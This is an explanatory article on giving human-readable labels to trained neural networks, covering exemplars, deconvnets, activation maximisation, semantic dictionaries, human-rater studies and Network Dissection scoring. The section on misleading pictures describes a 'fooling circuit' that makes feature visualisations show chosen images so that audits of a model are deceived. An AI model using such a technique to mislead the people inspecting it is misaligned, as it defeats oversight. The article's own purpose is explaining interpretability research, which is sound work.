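# Semantic Interpretable Neural Networks: Giving Human-Readable Meaning to a Network After It Is Trained

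## What it means to label a trained network

A semantic interpretable neural network is a neural network that people have given a readable meaning after training, in the form of names for what its parts respond to, pictures, or a graph or decision tree that describes how the parts work together. Liu and Xu (2023), in *Interpretable neural networks*, named the class and contrasted it with networks whose structure has a meaning before training starts. Both belong to interpretability research, which exists because a neural network learns its behaviour from examples and ends up as a long list of numbers that nobody can read directly. Much of the work concerns image classifiers, and researchers have applied many of the same methods to language models.

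### The parts of a small image classifier

Suppose a classifier sorts 28-by-28-pixel greyscale photographs into "beach" and "street". Its first layer has eight filters, each with a 3-by-3 grid of numbers called weights and one extra number called the bias. The computer lays a filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it, adds up the nine products and the bias, and replaces any negative total with zero. The result is the filter's *activation* at that position.

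Suppose one filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle, 1 down the right, and a bias of zero. Over a patch with brightness 0.1 on the left and 0.9 on the right, its activation is 3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.4. Over an evenly lit patch, it is 0. Over the mirror image of the first patch, the total is −2.4, so the activation is 0. This filter responds to edges where the picture brightens from left to right.

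The 3-by-3 grid fits into the image at 26 × 26 positions, which gives a grid of 676 activations called the *feature map*. A filter counts as one *unit* across all its positions. The next step averages each feature map into a single number, and a last layer of two neurons turns the eight averages into a score for "beach" and a score for "street". A neuron is a simpler unit that computes a weighted sum of its whole input, so it has one activation per image. *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs* (2025) uses the same averaging to treat filters and neurons alike. The classifier has 98 learned numbers, ten for each filter and nine for each output neuron.

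Working classifiers are the same thing on a larger scale. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a version of VGG-16 trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. VGG-16 is an image network with 13 convolutional layers (layers of filters), and the last of these alone has 512 units. According to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018), ResNet, another popular design, has about 50 million learned numbers and performs some ten billion operations per image. It has about 100 layers, each with between 64 and 2,048 filter outputs, so it has far fewer units than operations, which is much of the appeal of labelling units.

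Some papers use "unit" more broadly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), for example, counts any function that turns the input into a single number, including weighted mixtures of neurons. An early reason to use the broader sense comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which suggested that most of the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

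### Why training leaves the parts nameless

During training, a program compares the two output scores with the right answer for each photograph and adjusts all 98 numbers to reduce the error. The right answers determine what the two output neurons must mean, but the eight filters can come to mean anything that helps reduce the error. In *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, Zhang and Zhu (2018) attribute the black-box problem to this end-to-end learning, which makes it hard for people to follow the logic inside the network, apart from its final output.

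The edge filter above is readable because its nine weights form an obvious pattern over pixels. A filter in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 4,608 weights, and they apply to the feature maps of the 512 units in the previous layer, so a person can learn almost nothing by looking at the weights.

A unit's position in its layer is no help either. Exchange filter 3 and filter 7 of the small classifier, along with the weights that lead from them to the outputs, and every prediction stays the same. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes this out for a hidden layer of $N$ neurons:

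$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{\pi(j)}\,\sigma\big(w_{\pi(j)}^{\top}x+b_{\pi(j)}\big)=\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma\big(w_j^{\top}x+b_j\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the incoming weights and bias of neuron $j$, $a_j$ are its outgoing weights, $\sigma$ sets negative totals to zero, and $\pi$ is any reordering of the neurons. Both sides add the same terms in a different order. Eight filters can be ordered in 40,320 ways, all of which give the same classifier. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey of such redundancies, opens with the example of swapping hidden units. A name like "unit 150" therefore refers to a position in one particular set of weights, and a second training run could put something else there.

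The size of an activation is similarly arbitrary. Multiplying a filter's weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the 2.4 above to 24 but does not change the predictions. Bau and colleagues count a unit as active where its activation is in the top 1 per cent of all its activations, so this rescaling does not change where the unit counts as active.

Units can still have meaning, but somebody has to find it by experiment. Bau and colleagues found that unit 150 in their VGG-16 responds to airplanes. The network's training classes included airfields, hangars and runways, but not airplanes.

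### Liu and Xu's division

Liu and Xu classify interpretable networks by when they get their meaning. In what they call a *model decomposition* network, the designer starts with an equation or algorithm that people already understand, splits it into steps, and turns the steps into layers, as in algorithm unrolling. In one network for simulating waves, the trainable weights correspond to the wave's speed and the length of the time step, so a physicist can read them as physical quantities.

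An engineer makes a *semantic* network in the reverse order, by taking a network that already works and attaching meaning to it. Liu and Xu compare model decomposition to deduction from known laws and the semantic approach to induction from experience. They also think the two suit different tasks. For example, nobody has a physical equation for recognizing a cat in a picture, but people can name features such as its ears and tail, while a differential equation has no such features to name.

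They divide the semantic class into three branches, according to what the engineer gets to work with:

- *Vision* covers methods that display a layer's feature maps, as heat maps or projected back onto the pixels of the input.
- *Logic* covers decision trees, which a person can follow from the top question down to an answer.
- *Attributes* covers semantic graphs, whose nodes stand for features or properties. In the review's example ears, tail, fur and forehead lines describe a tiger, and a cat has all of these except the forehead lines, so the tiger becomes the list 1, 1, 1, 1 and the cat 1, 1, 1, 0.

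The review defines semantic networks as "post-network-design", with meaning added to a finished black box, but some of the methods it includes don't fit this definition. Its logic category includes tree regularisation, which steers the network while it trains, and its attributes category includes knowledge graphs that a person must draw up before training. Extracting an explanatory graph from a finished network does fit, and Liu and Xu say that doing so has no effect on the network's structure. The core of the class is this kind of *post-design labelling*, which gives meaning to the parts of a network after design and training, without changing it. A *design-first* network has layers, weights or units that are assigned a meaning before training.

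Post-design labelling is a form of what most of the literature calls *post hoc* interpretability. The alternative has several names, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats "self-interpretable", "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as synonyms. The class it describes partly overlaps with model decomposition. A self-interpretable network must produce an explanation along with each prediction, but it can do so without any equation from physics, by comparing the input with stored examples or by first predicting named concepts.

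The line between the camps is blurry. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates transparency (how the model works) from post hoc explanation (what else we can learn from it), but adds that the division is not absolute, since some post hoc analysis tries to work out what a model's parameters do. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) keeps the distinction but sorts methods first by the part of the network they explain (weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations), on the grounds that this usually matters more to an engineer than whether a method is applied during or after training.

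### Labels, explanations of predictions, readable networks

A *label for a part*, such as "unit 150 detects airplanes", is a general claim about how the unit responds to any image. An *explanation of one prediction*, such as "the network called this photograph an airfield because of the pixels in the upper left", may be right without showing what any unit detects. People often confuse the two, partly because both tend to be shown as a coloured overlay on a photograph. Bau and colleagues distinguish methods that highlight influential pixels, which show *where* a network looks, from their own aim of finding out *what* it is looking for.

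Gilpin and colleagues make the same distinction with an analogy from programming. They compare explaining a prediction to tracing a program as it runs on one input, and explaining a representation to describing the program's data structures. A complete list of unit labels for VGG-16 would still not show which units determined its prediction for a particular photograph.

To call something a *network that is itself readable* is to claim that it computes through parts whose meaning the designer chose. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) calls this the "transparent box design" problem and treats it as separate from explaining a whole model, explaining a single outcome and inspecting a model's insides. Labelling units is a case of inspecting the insides.

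### In what sense a labelled black box is interpretable

Liu and Xu acknowledge that the interpretability in the vision branch lies in the visualisation, and that the model itself "is still a 'black box.'" It is fair to ask why such a model should count as an interpretable neural network.

By some definitions, labelling a trained network does not make it interpretable. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey, notes that the field still has no formal definition of interpretability, but describes it as a passive characteristic of a model, the extent to which the model makes sense to humans. Its examples are sparse linear models and shallow decision trees, which people can often read without separate explanation tools. A convolutional network that needs a visualisation tool is poorly interpretable by that standard.

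In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks are already explainable. Given the weights and the input, anyone with enough patience can derive the output step by step. This derivation is an explanation, even if its length makes it hard to understand. In their account, a person interprets an explanation by turning it into another that is easier to understand, and the result may be partial or approximate.

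This view seems to fit post-design labelling better. Before labelling, VGG-16 has one explanation, which is complete but useless to a human reader. Labelling adds a second, much shorter explanation that covers some of its units. The network itself doesn't change, so "interpretable" describes what people have managed to do with it. The value of the labelling depends on whether the shorter explanation is true, and a readable explanation can be false.

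### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines the standard terms for judging explanations of a model's predictions. An interpretation is *plausible* to the degree that it convinces people and *faithful* to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. The equivalent of faithfulness for a label is that it correctly describes what the unit computes across the inputs the label is meant to cover.

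The label that seems to fit a neuron can depend on the text used to test it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examines neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, a language model from Google, by finding the sentences that activate it most strongly. In a large collection of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, which would suggest the label "song titles". When the same unmodified model was given sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones reported dated events, such as talks about a new football stadium and a mid-air ramming in the Battle of Britain. With sentences from novels, the top ones described characters taking a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat.

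Neuron 221 was typical. Two annotators looked at sets of ten top sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons, and both found a pattern in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for sets of ten sentences drawn at random, so the patterns were real. But they changed with the source of the text, and the average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Most awkwardly, both annotators also found patterns in 82 per cent of random mixtures of neurons, which nobody would expect to mean anything in particular. Bolukbasi and colleagues suspect that the model places similar sentences close together, so the extreme sentences in almost any direction resemble one another. The samples are small and come from a single 2018 model, but one case is enough to show that a pattern can convince two careful readers and still fail to describe the unit.

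The label "song titles" may still be useful for Quora questions, and Jacovi and Goldberg would allow for that. They think strict faithfulness is a "unicorn", since any interpretation simplifies and will be wrong somewhere, and they want researchers to report how faithful an interpretation is and on which inputs. They also argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an interpretation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the interpretation. They hold design-first networks to the same standard and regard their "inherent" interpretability as a claim to verify like any other.

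This matters for the safety assessment of autonomous vehicles, a use that Liu and Xu propose for visualisation. They cite a standard under which, as they describe it, a classifier's result is acceptable only if it agrees with human expectations, which is to say only if it is plausible. An engineer who sees a feature map activate over a pedestrian has learned something, but perhaps less than they think.

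### The limits the review concedes

Liu and Xu admit two difficulties with the semantic approach. First, someone must build what they call a massive semantic library before the semantic information in a network can be used, and they expect this to take experts a great deal of manual work. Second, methods based on decision trees only suit fairly common tasks in which the nodes can be disentangled. Bau and colleagues, for example, needed a large library for their labeling. They scored each unit against 1,825 visual concepts and relied on a second computer vision model to mark where each concept appears in an image. Even a library of that size omits any concept its makers didn't think of.

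The other difficulty is the lack of ground truth, meaning an independent record of the right answer. The output of the beach-and-street classifier can be checked because somebody knows which photographs show beaches, but there is no such record for filter 5. Liu and Xu say it is unknown whether layers or elements correspond one-to-one to meanings. Zhang and Zhu give a reason to doubt that they do, since a single filter high up in a network may respond to both the head and the tail of an animal. Liu and Xu conclude that evaluating the inner parts of a network is unfeasible without ground truth for them.

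*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers have to rely on indirect measures whose results can differ between tasks and models. But the review's word "unfeasible" is too strong, because some tests don't require knowing what a unit really does. Bolukbasi and colleagues discredited the song-title label for neuron 221 by changing the dataset. Bau and colleagues forced selected units to output zero and measured which kinds of scene the network then failed to recognise.

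## Pictures of what a unit responds to

Naming a unit requires some idea of what activates it, and the easiest way to get one is to look at examples. A researcher runs a dataset of images through the network, records the unit's activation on each one, and looks at the few with the highest activations, often nine. These images are the unit's *exemplars*. A filter produces a feature map for each image instead of a single number, so the researcher ranks the images by the map's average or peak, and can crop each image to the patch where the activation was highest.

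For the edge filter in the beach-and-street classifier, the top patches might show a dark doorway beside a white wall, a parasol pole against the sky and the shadowed side of a parked van. "Doorway" would be a bad label, but the shared edge is fairly easy to spot when nine patches are side by side.

Exemplars are real photographs that did activate the unit, so errors come in only when a person decides what the photographs have in common. That can be hard, because features rarely appear alone. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit sensitive to feathers. Its exemplars would probably be birds, so they would also contain beaks, claws, greenery and sky. Exemplars also depend on the choice of dataset, as neuron 221 in BERT showed. Deconvolution and activation maximisation are two attempts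 to remove whatever doesn't affect the unit.

### Projecting an activation back onto the pixels

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) traces one activation on one photograph back through the layers to the pixels that produced it. Its tool, a *deconvolutional network* (deconvnet), reuses the trained network's filters and applies the layers in reverse order, so it needs no training of its own.

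The awkward step to reverse is *max pooling*, which many image networks use to shrink their feature maps. Max pooling divides a map into blocks and keeps only the largest number in each. With 2-by-2 blocks, a 4-by-4 map shrinks like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3&0&2\\0&2&5&1\\4&0&1&0\\1&2&0&3\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}3&5\\4&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Nobody can recover the sixteen numbers from the four, but a program can record where each maximum was. Zeiler and Fergus call these records *switches*. Here the upper 3 came from row 1, column 2; the 5 from row 2, column 3; the 4 from row 3, column 1; and the lower 3 from row 4, column 4.

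Now suppose somebody wants a picture of a unit in a later layer. They set every other activation in that layer to zero and pass the remaining one down through the deconvnet. Say that by the time the signal reaches the pooled map, it consists of the numbers 2, −1, 0 and 6. Three steps take it through the next layer down:

1. *Unpool.* Put each number back where its block's maximum was, and fill the other positions with zeros.
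2. *Rectify.* Apply ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, because the network's own feature maps never contain negative numbers.
3. *Filter.* Spread each remaining number over the patch that the filter covered at that position, in proportion to the filter's weights.

The first two steps give:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\0&6\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&2&0&0\\0&0&-1&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&6\end{pmatrix}\;\rightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}0&2&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&6\end{pmatrix}$$

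If the map belongs to the edge filter, which has −1 down its left column and 1 down its right, the 2 darkens the left column of its 3-by-3 patch by 2 and brightens the right column by 2. The 6 does the same to its own patch, three times as strongly. The result is a 6-by-6 picture of two vertical edges, a faint one near the top and a strong one at the bottom right. Programs compute this picture by flipping the filter vertically and horizontally and sliding it over the map. Zeiler and Fergus call the flipped filter "transposed". A real layer has many filters, whose contributions add up, and the deconvnet repeats the three steps until it reaches the pixels.

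The finished picture resembles a small piece of the original photograph in which the parts that caused the activation stand out. Zeiler and Fergus made such pictures for the top nine exemplars of units in an eight-layer network trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Units in the second layer responded to corners and coloured edges, and some in the third to textures such as mesh. The fourth layer had units for dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth had units for whole keyboards and dogs. The nine patches for one fifth-layer unit seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the unit was responding to grass in the background.

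The pictures also helped Zeiler and Fergus improve a record-breaking 2012 network. They saw distorted patterns in its second layer and traced them to the wide spacing of the first layer's filter positions. Halving the spacing and making the filters smaller improved classification.

To check the pictures, they slid a grey square across three test photographs and recorded the activation of a fifth-layer unit in each. The activation fell sharply when the square covered the region that the picture showed. This is good evidence that the pictures are accurate for those units, but it comes from only three photographs. The test also showed that a picture of one unit may reveal little about the network's final answer. In a photograph of a car, the strongest unit responded to text on the car, but the classification depended most on the wheel.

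Another limitation is that each deconvnet picture is specific to one photograph. A second photograph could produce the same four pooled numbers from maxima in other corners of the blocks. The switches would then send the 2 and the 6 to different places, changing the picture even though the network was the same. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) makes this objection and concludes that the method does not directly visualise learned features. The paper's network had no max pooling, so it needed no switches, but the deconvnet then failed to produce sharp, recognisable pictures for the higher layers. The paper's alternative, *guided backpropagation*, did produce them, but they still depend on the photograph because the method uses the pattern of activations that the photograph caused.

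### Growing a picture from noise

*Activation maximisation*, which Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, does without the photograph. A program starts with random noise, keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation. The literature often calls the resulting images *feature visualisations*. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) sets out the plain version, a search for the image $x$ with the highest activation $a(x)$. Practical versions usually add some way of discouraging unnatural images, such as a penalty $R(x)$:

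$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\;\big[a(x)-\lambda R(x)\big]$$

There are far too many possible images to try them all, so the program uses gradient ascent. At each step, it calculates how much the total would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and then adjusts every pixel in the direction that helps:

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\left(\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}-\lambda\frac{\partial R}{\partial x}\right)$$

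Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty.

The edge filter is simple enough to solve by hand for a single 3-by-3 patch, with brightness measured from mid-grey so that darker pixels are negative. As long as the activation is above zero, its gradient is the filter's grid of weights $w$. Each step therefore darkens the left column and brightens the right, and without a penalty this would go on forever. If $R(x)$ is the sum of the squared brightness values, the ascent stops at $x = w/(2\lambda)$. This is a picture of the filter itself, with lower contrast for larger $\lambda$. Zeiler and Fergus object that activation maximisation needs careful initialisation, and the example shows one reason. If the starting patch gives a negative total, the activation and its gradient are both zero, so ascent on the activation never changes the pixels.

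Without any such restraint, the picture for a unit in a deep network usually looks like noise. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes these images as "fooling" inputs, which strongly activate a unit without resembling natural images. Photographs make up a tiny fraction of all possible images, and maximizing $a(x)$ alone doesn't restrict the search to them. Penalties help, and so does shifting and rotating the image slightly between steps, which disrupts fragile pixel patterns. Some recent methods adjust the prompt of an image generator instead of the pixels.

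All these remedies make the picture easier to read by excluding images that the unit may respond to just as strongly. *A Distributional View* warns that hand-designed constraints can introduce their own biases. If a picture shows a smooth, rounded eye, the smoothness could come from the unit or from $R$.

The settings also need tuning, and researchers had mostly tuned them for one network, GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that these settings worked poorly on other networks, and that the best values could differ even between two units in the same layer. One setting controls how strongly the program pushes the pictures in a batch to differ, so that a polysemantic unit (one that responds to several unrelated things) does not get nine pictures of the same thing. Zimmermann and colleagues searched for the largest value of this setting at which the pictures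 still activated the unit at least as strongly as every photograph in the dataset. A batch took between 2 and 90 minutes on one graphics processor.

Strong activation doesn't guarantee a clear picture. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies feature visualization to TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain responses. For the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces, the pictures were face-like, but the clearest face did not have the highest predicted activation. The paper therefore recommends choosing representative pictures by eye from several runs. This is sensible for an illustration, but it lets someone who expects a face choose the run that shows one.

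### Semantic dictionaries

A layer can have hundreds of units, so pictures of single units soon become hard to keep track of. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), by Chris Olah and colleagues, organises them into a *semantic dictionary*. At each position in an image, GoogLeNet produces a list of activations, one for each unit in the layer. The semantic dictionary pairs each activation with a synthetic picture of what that unit responds to, and sorts the list by activation size. For a position over the ear in a photograph of a Labrador, the reader sees pictures of a floppy ear, a dog's snout or some fur instead of unit numbers.

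Olah and colleagues prefer pictures to words because words lose detail. GoogLeNet has several units that respond to floppy ears, and these units seem to differ in how droopy and long the ears are and what surrounds them. Most people would recognise the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water, but it has no good name, and some of what a network learns may be entirely unfamiliar to people. A dictionary of pictures also doesn't need a prepared list of concepts, so it avoids some of the manual work that Liu and Xu expect a semantic library to require.

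A floppy-ear entry does not show whether the ear affected the classification. Olah and colleagues estimate this by multiplying each activation by the rate at which the class score rises as the activation increases. This is a simple approximation, and they suspect that none of the existing methods is quite right. They also found that even a few hundred pictures can overwhelm a reader, so they merged activations that tend to occur together into a small number of groups. The program has to calculate new groups for each photograph. They chose GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, so it may be a favourable case.

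### Whether the pictures help people

The semantic dictionary uses synthetic pictures to avoid the feathers-and-birds problem. If a synthetic picture contains only what matters to the unit, people who study the picture should be good at predicting how the unit will respond to new images.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well reference images help people predict what activates units in GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would give a score of 50 per cent. In the first experiment, ten participants scored 82 per cent with synthetic images, made by a method that Olah and colleagues had published in 2017, and 92 per cent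 with natural images, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Participants were also more confident with natural images, and their correct answers came 3.7 seconds faster on average.

In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap widened to 91 per cent with exemplars against 72 per cent with synthetic pictures. Participants who already knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Exemplars still did better when participants saw only one reference image, with 73 per cent against about 65, and on units hand-picked as easy to interpret.

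The exemplars arguably had an unfair advantage because they were photographs, like the test images. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly supposed to show how units behave on natural inputs. That is reasonable, but participants could still have matched the photographs by their general look without working out which part the unit responded to.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made that strategy much less useful in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered up. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it reduced it least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly. Synthetic pictures should help most in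 this task, because it tests whether people can tell which part of the image causes the activation.

The study recruited 323 crowdworkers and gave different groups different references. Those with synthetic pictures scored 67 per cent, and those with exemplars, a mixture of both, or exemplars blurred except for the key patch scored 66 to 67 per cent. People with no reference images scored 60 per cent, and always choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible scores 63 per cent. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the two lead authors took the test and did only one to six percentage points better. A square mask is imprecise, though, and a more precise one might reveal a larger benefit.

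Both studies used a single network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel then had more than 1,900 crowdworkers do the task of choosing between two photographs for 767 units from nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million learned numbers, and their training sets ranged from 1 million to 400 million images. Crowdworkers scored about 80 per cent with exemplars on every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Scores were lower with synthetic pictures on every network where the researchers tried them. They did not try synthetic pictures on vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a grid of patches, because they found no way of making the pictures that they considered justified.

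They also made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. The test photographs had originally come from the very top and bottom of the ranking, but now the strongly activating one came from the 99th percentile, so it still outranked 99 per cent of the dataset. Scores with exemplars dropped sharply, and scores with synthetic pictures fell almost to chance. This is perhaps the most damaging result for using such pictures to label units, because a label like "detects dogs" is a claim about all images, and people who had studied a unit's best examples could hardly predict its response to slightly weaker ones.

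Even the original scores may overstate how informative the pictures are. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the two-choice task for two networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which contain little or no information about the unit. Chance was 50 per cent, but participants scored 60 per cent for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 54 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could still see the weakly activating references, so they could rule out an answer by noticing what the unit did not respond to. ResNet-50 had scored higher than ViT-B/32 in the nine-network study, by 83 to 80 per cent, but ViT-B/32 is ahead when each score is measured from that network's result in this test instead of from 50 per cent.

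### Pictures that mislead

Participants in these studies saw imperfect pictures, but nobody had manipulated them to mislead. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, shows that somebody with access to a network can do so. They add a *fooling circuit* that leaves the network's accuracy on ImageNet unchanged but makes activation maximisation produce whatever pictures they choose. They made it produce the Mona Lisa, and also pictures belonging to unrelated units.

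The trick can work because activation maximisation starts from noise and passes through images unlike any real photograph. A network's accuracy on photographs puts little constraint on how its units respond to those images.

An auditor inspecting a supplier's model has good reason to worry about this. But if nobody has tampered with the network, a defender of synthetic pictures can point to the 82 per cent score in Borowski and colleagues' experiment, since people could not have done so well if the pictures were unrelated to the units.

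Exemplars also provide an easy check on optimised pictures. If the optimised picture for a unit shows the Mona Lisa and its exemplars are all photographs of dogs, something is wrong. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) compares the two kinds of picture for an image generator, using features from a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions). For feature 10331, the exemplars contained human figures, and so did the optimised pictures at two of the three stages of image generation where the feature was most active. The optimised pictures at the other stage were plain, so an investigator who had tried only that stage would have learned nothing about the feature.

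Heat maps, which colour the pixels that influenced an activation or a prediction, can mislead without any tampering. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the right explanation. They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back one layer at a time, and redrew the heat map after each change. This erases what the network learned, so a heat map that stays the same throughout cannot be showing it. Maps made from plain gradients changed, but maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers. The guided backpropagation maps still looked convincing because they traced the object's outlines.

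Almost any map will highlight a single dog photographed against a blank wall, so an unchanged map is arguably stronger evidence when the scene is cluttered. Passing the test also doesn't show that a heat map is accurate, because the map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

### Somebody has to read the picture

Even when a picture is accurate, a person still has to decide what it shows. Colin and colleagues measured how well people do this. For each feature, they showed participants a synthetic picture, nine exemplars and heat maps together. Some participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers six vision transformers and 377 people, and the features again came from sparse autoencoders.

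On the clicking task, where chance is 50, people scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs and 71 for DINOv2, a general-purpose network trained without labels. Features that were active in a small, definite region were easier to locate and describe than diffuse ones, probably because the viewer of a diffuse feature has to guess what several large areas have in common. The clicking score still depends on a heat map for its correct answers, but the ranking of the networks stayed broadly the same when Colin and colleagues used a different heat-map method.

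The descriptions are closer to what labelling requires. Colin and colleagues used a language model to score how closely different people's descriptions of the same feature matched in meaning. The median score was 0.52 for the transformer trained on labelled photographs and 0.43 for DINOv2, the lowest of the six networks. Yet participants felt more confident about DINOv2's features than about those of any other network.

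A semantic dictionary has the same problem. One person may label the picture of a floppy ear "ear", while another labels it "brown fur" or "spaniel", and they can't tell from the picture who is right. Network Dissection, the method Bau and colleagues used for their airplane unit, compares activations with images in which the concepts are already marked, so the viewer doesn't have to choose the label.

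## Concept labels scored against annotated images

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method of labelling a unit with the concept whose annotated regions best match the places where the unit is active. The 2020 study of VGG-16 used an updated version.

### How a unit gets its label

The images come from Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled", which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most annotations mark exactly which pixels belong to a concept, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Coverage is uneven, averaging 38 images per scene concept and more than 59,000 per colour.

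The method labels a unit in five steps:

1. *Record.* Run every Broden image through the trained network and store the unit's feature maps. Nothing in the network changes.
2. *Set a threshold.* Find the value $T_k$ that only 0.5 per cent of unit $k$'s activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. *Draw a mask.* Feature maps in later layers are much coarser than the image, so enlarge each map to the size of the annotations by interpolation (upsampling). Then mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$.
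4. *Score.* Compare the unit's masks with the annotations for every concept, using intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together.
5. *Label.* Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

For unit $k$ and concept $c$, the score is

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

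where $M_k(x)$ is the unit's mask on image $x$, $L_c(x)$ is the region annotated with the concept, and the bars count pixels. The sums run over all images before the division, so a unit can't earn a high score from a few good matches. They leave out images with no labels of the concept's type, since a photograph in which nobody annotated materials can't show whether a unit responds to wood.

Bau and colleagues call a unit that passes the cut-off a *detector* for its concept. They measure how interpretable a layer is by its number of *unique detectors*, the number of different concepts its units detect. Ten units that all detect dogs count as one unique detector.

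### What an IoU above 0.04 certifies

Suppose that a unit's masks cover 1,000 pixels across the dataset, the concept "water" covers 5,000, and 300 pixels belong to both:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{300}{1000+5000-300}=\frac{300}{5700}\approx 0.053$$

The unit counts as a water detector, although its mask covers 6 per cent of the water and 70 per cent of the mask lies elsewhere. An overlap of 231 pixels between the mask and the water would have been enough for the unit to qualify.

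The 0.04 threshold is low, but it is well above chance. If 1,000 pixels are 0.5 per cent of the total, the dataset has 200,000 pixels and water covers 2.5 per cent of them. A mask of 1,000 pixels placed at random would share about 25 pixels with the water, for an IoU of 0.004. The unit's mask shares twelve times as many. A random mask of this size would have an expected IoU of about 0.005 at most, however large the concept. A score above 0.04 is therefore decent evidence that the unit is more active on water than elsewhere, but it doesn't establish that the unit responds mainly to water, which the word "detector" suggests.

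For very common concepts, the same cut-off is too strict. If brown covers 40,000 of the 200,000 pixels, a unit whose 1,000-pixel mask falls entirely within brown areas scores only 1,000/40,000 = 0.025, which is too low to pass as a brown detector.

Real labels often fit their units less closely than the one in the example. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) measured the labels that Network Dissection gives to units in the last layer of ResNet-18, a small version of ResNet. On average, only 14 per cent of a unit's mask lay inside its concept, and the mask covered 15 per cent of the concept's area. The best units do far better. A train detector in the much deeper ResNet-152 scores 0.293, whereas the two best house detectors in VGG-16 score 0.070. Anyone who publishes unit labels should therefore include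 their scores.

A fairly high score doesn't guarantee a good label. One GoogLeNet unit matches "airplane" with an IoU of 0.144, but Bau and colleagues note that it responds to white ellipsoids as well as jets. They also report that moving the IoU cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. The 0.04 cut-off is therefore reasonable for comparing networks, but passing it is weak evidence for any single label.

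### What human raters accepted

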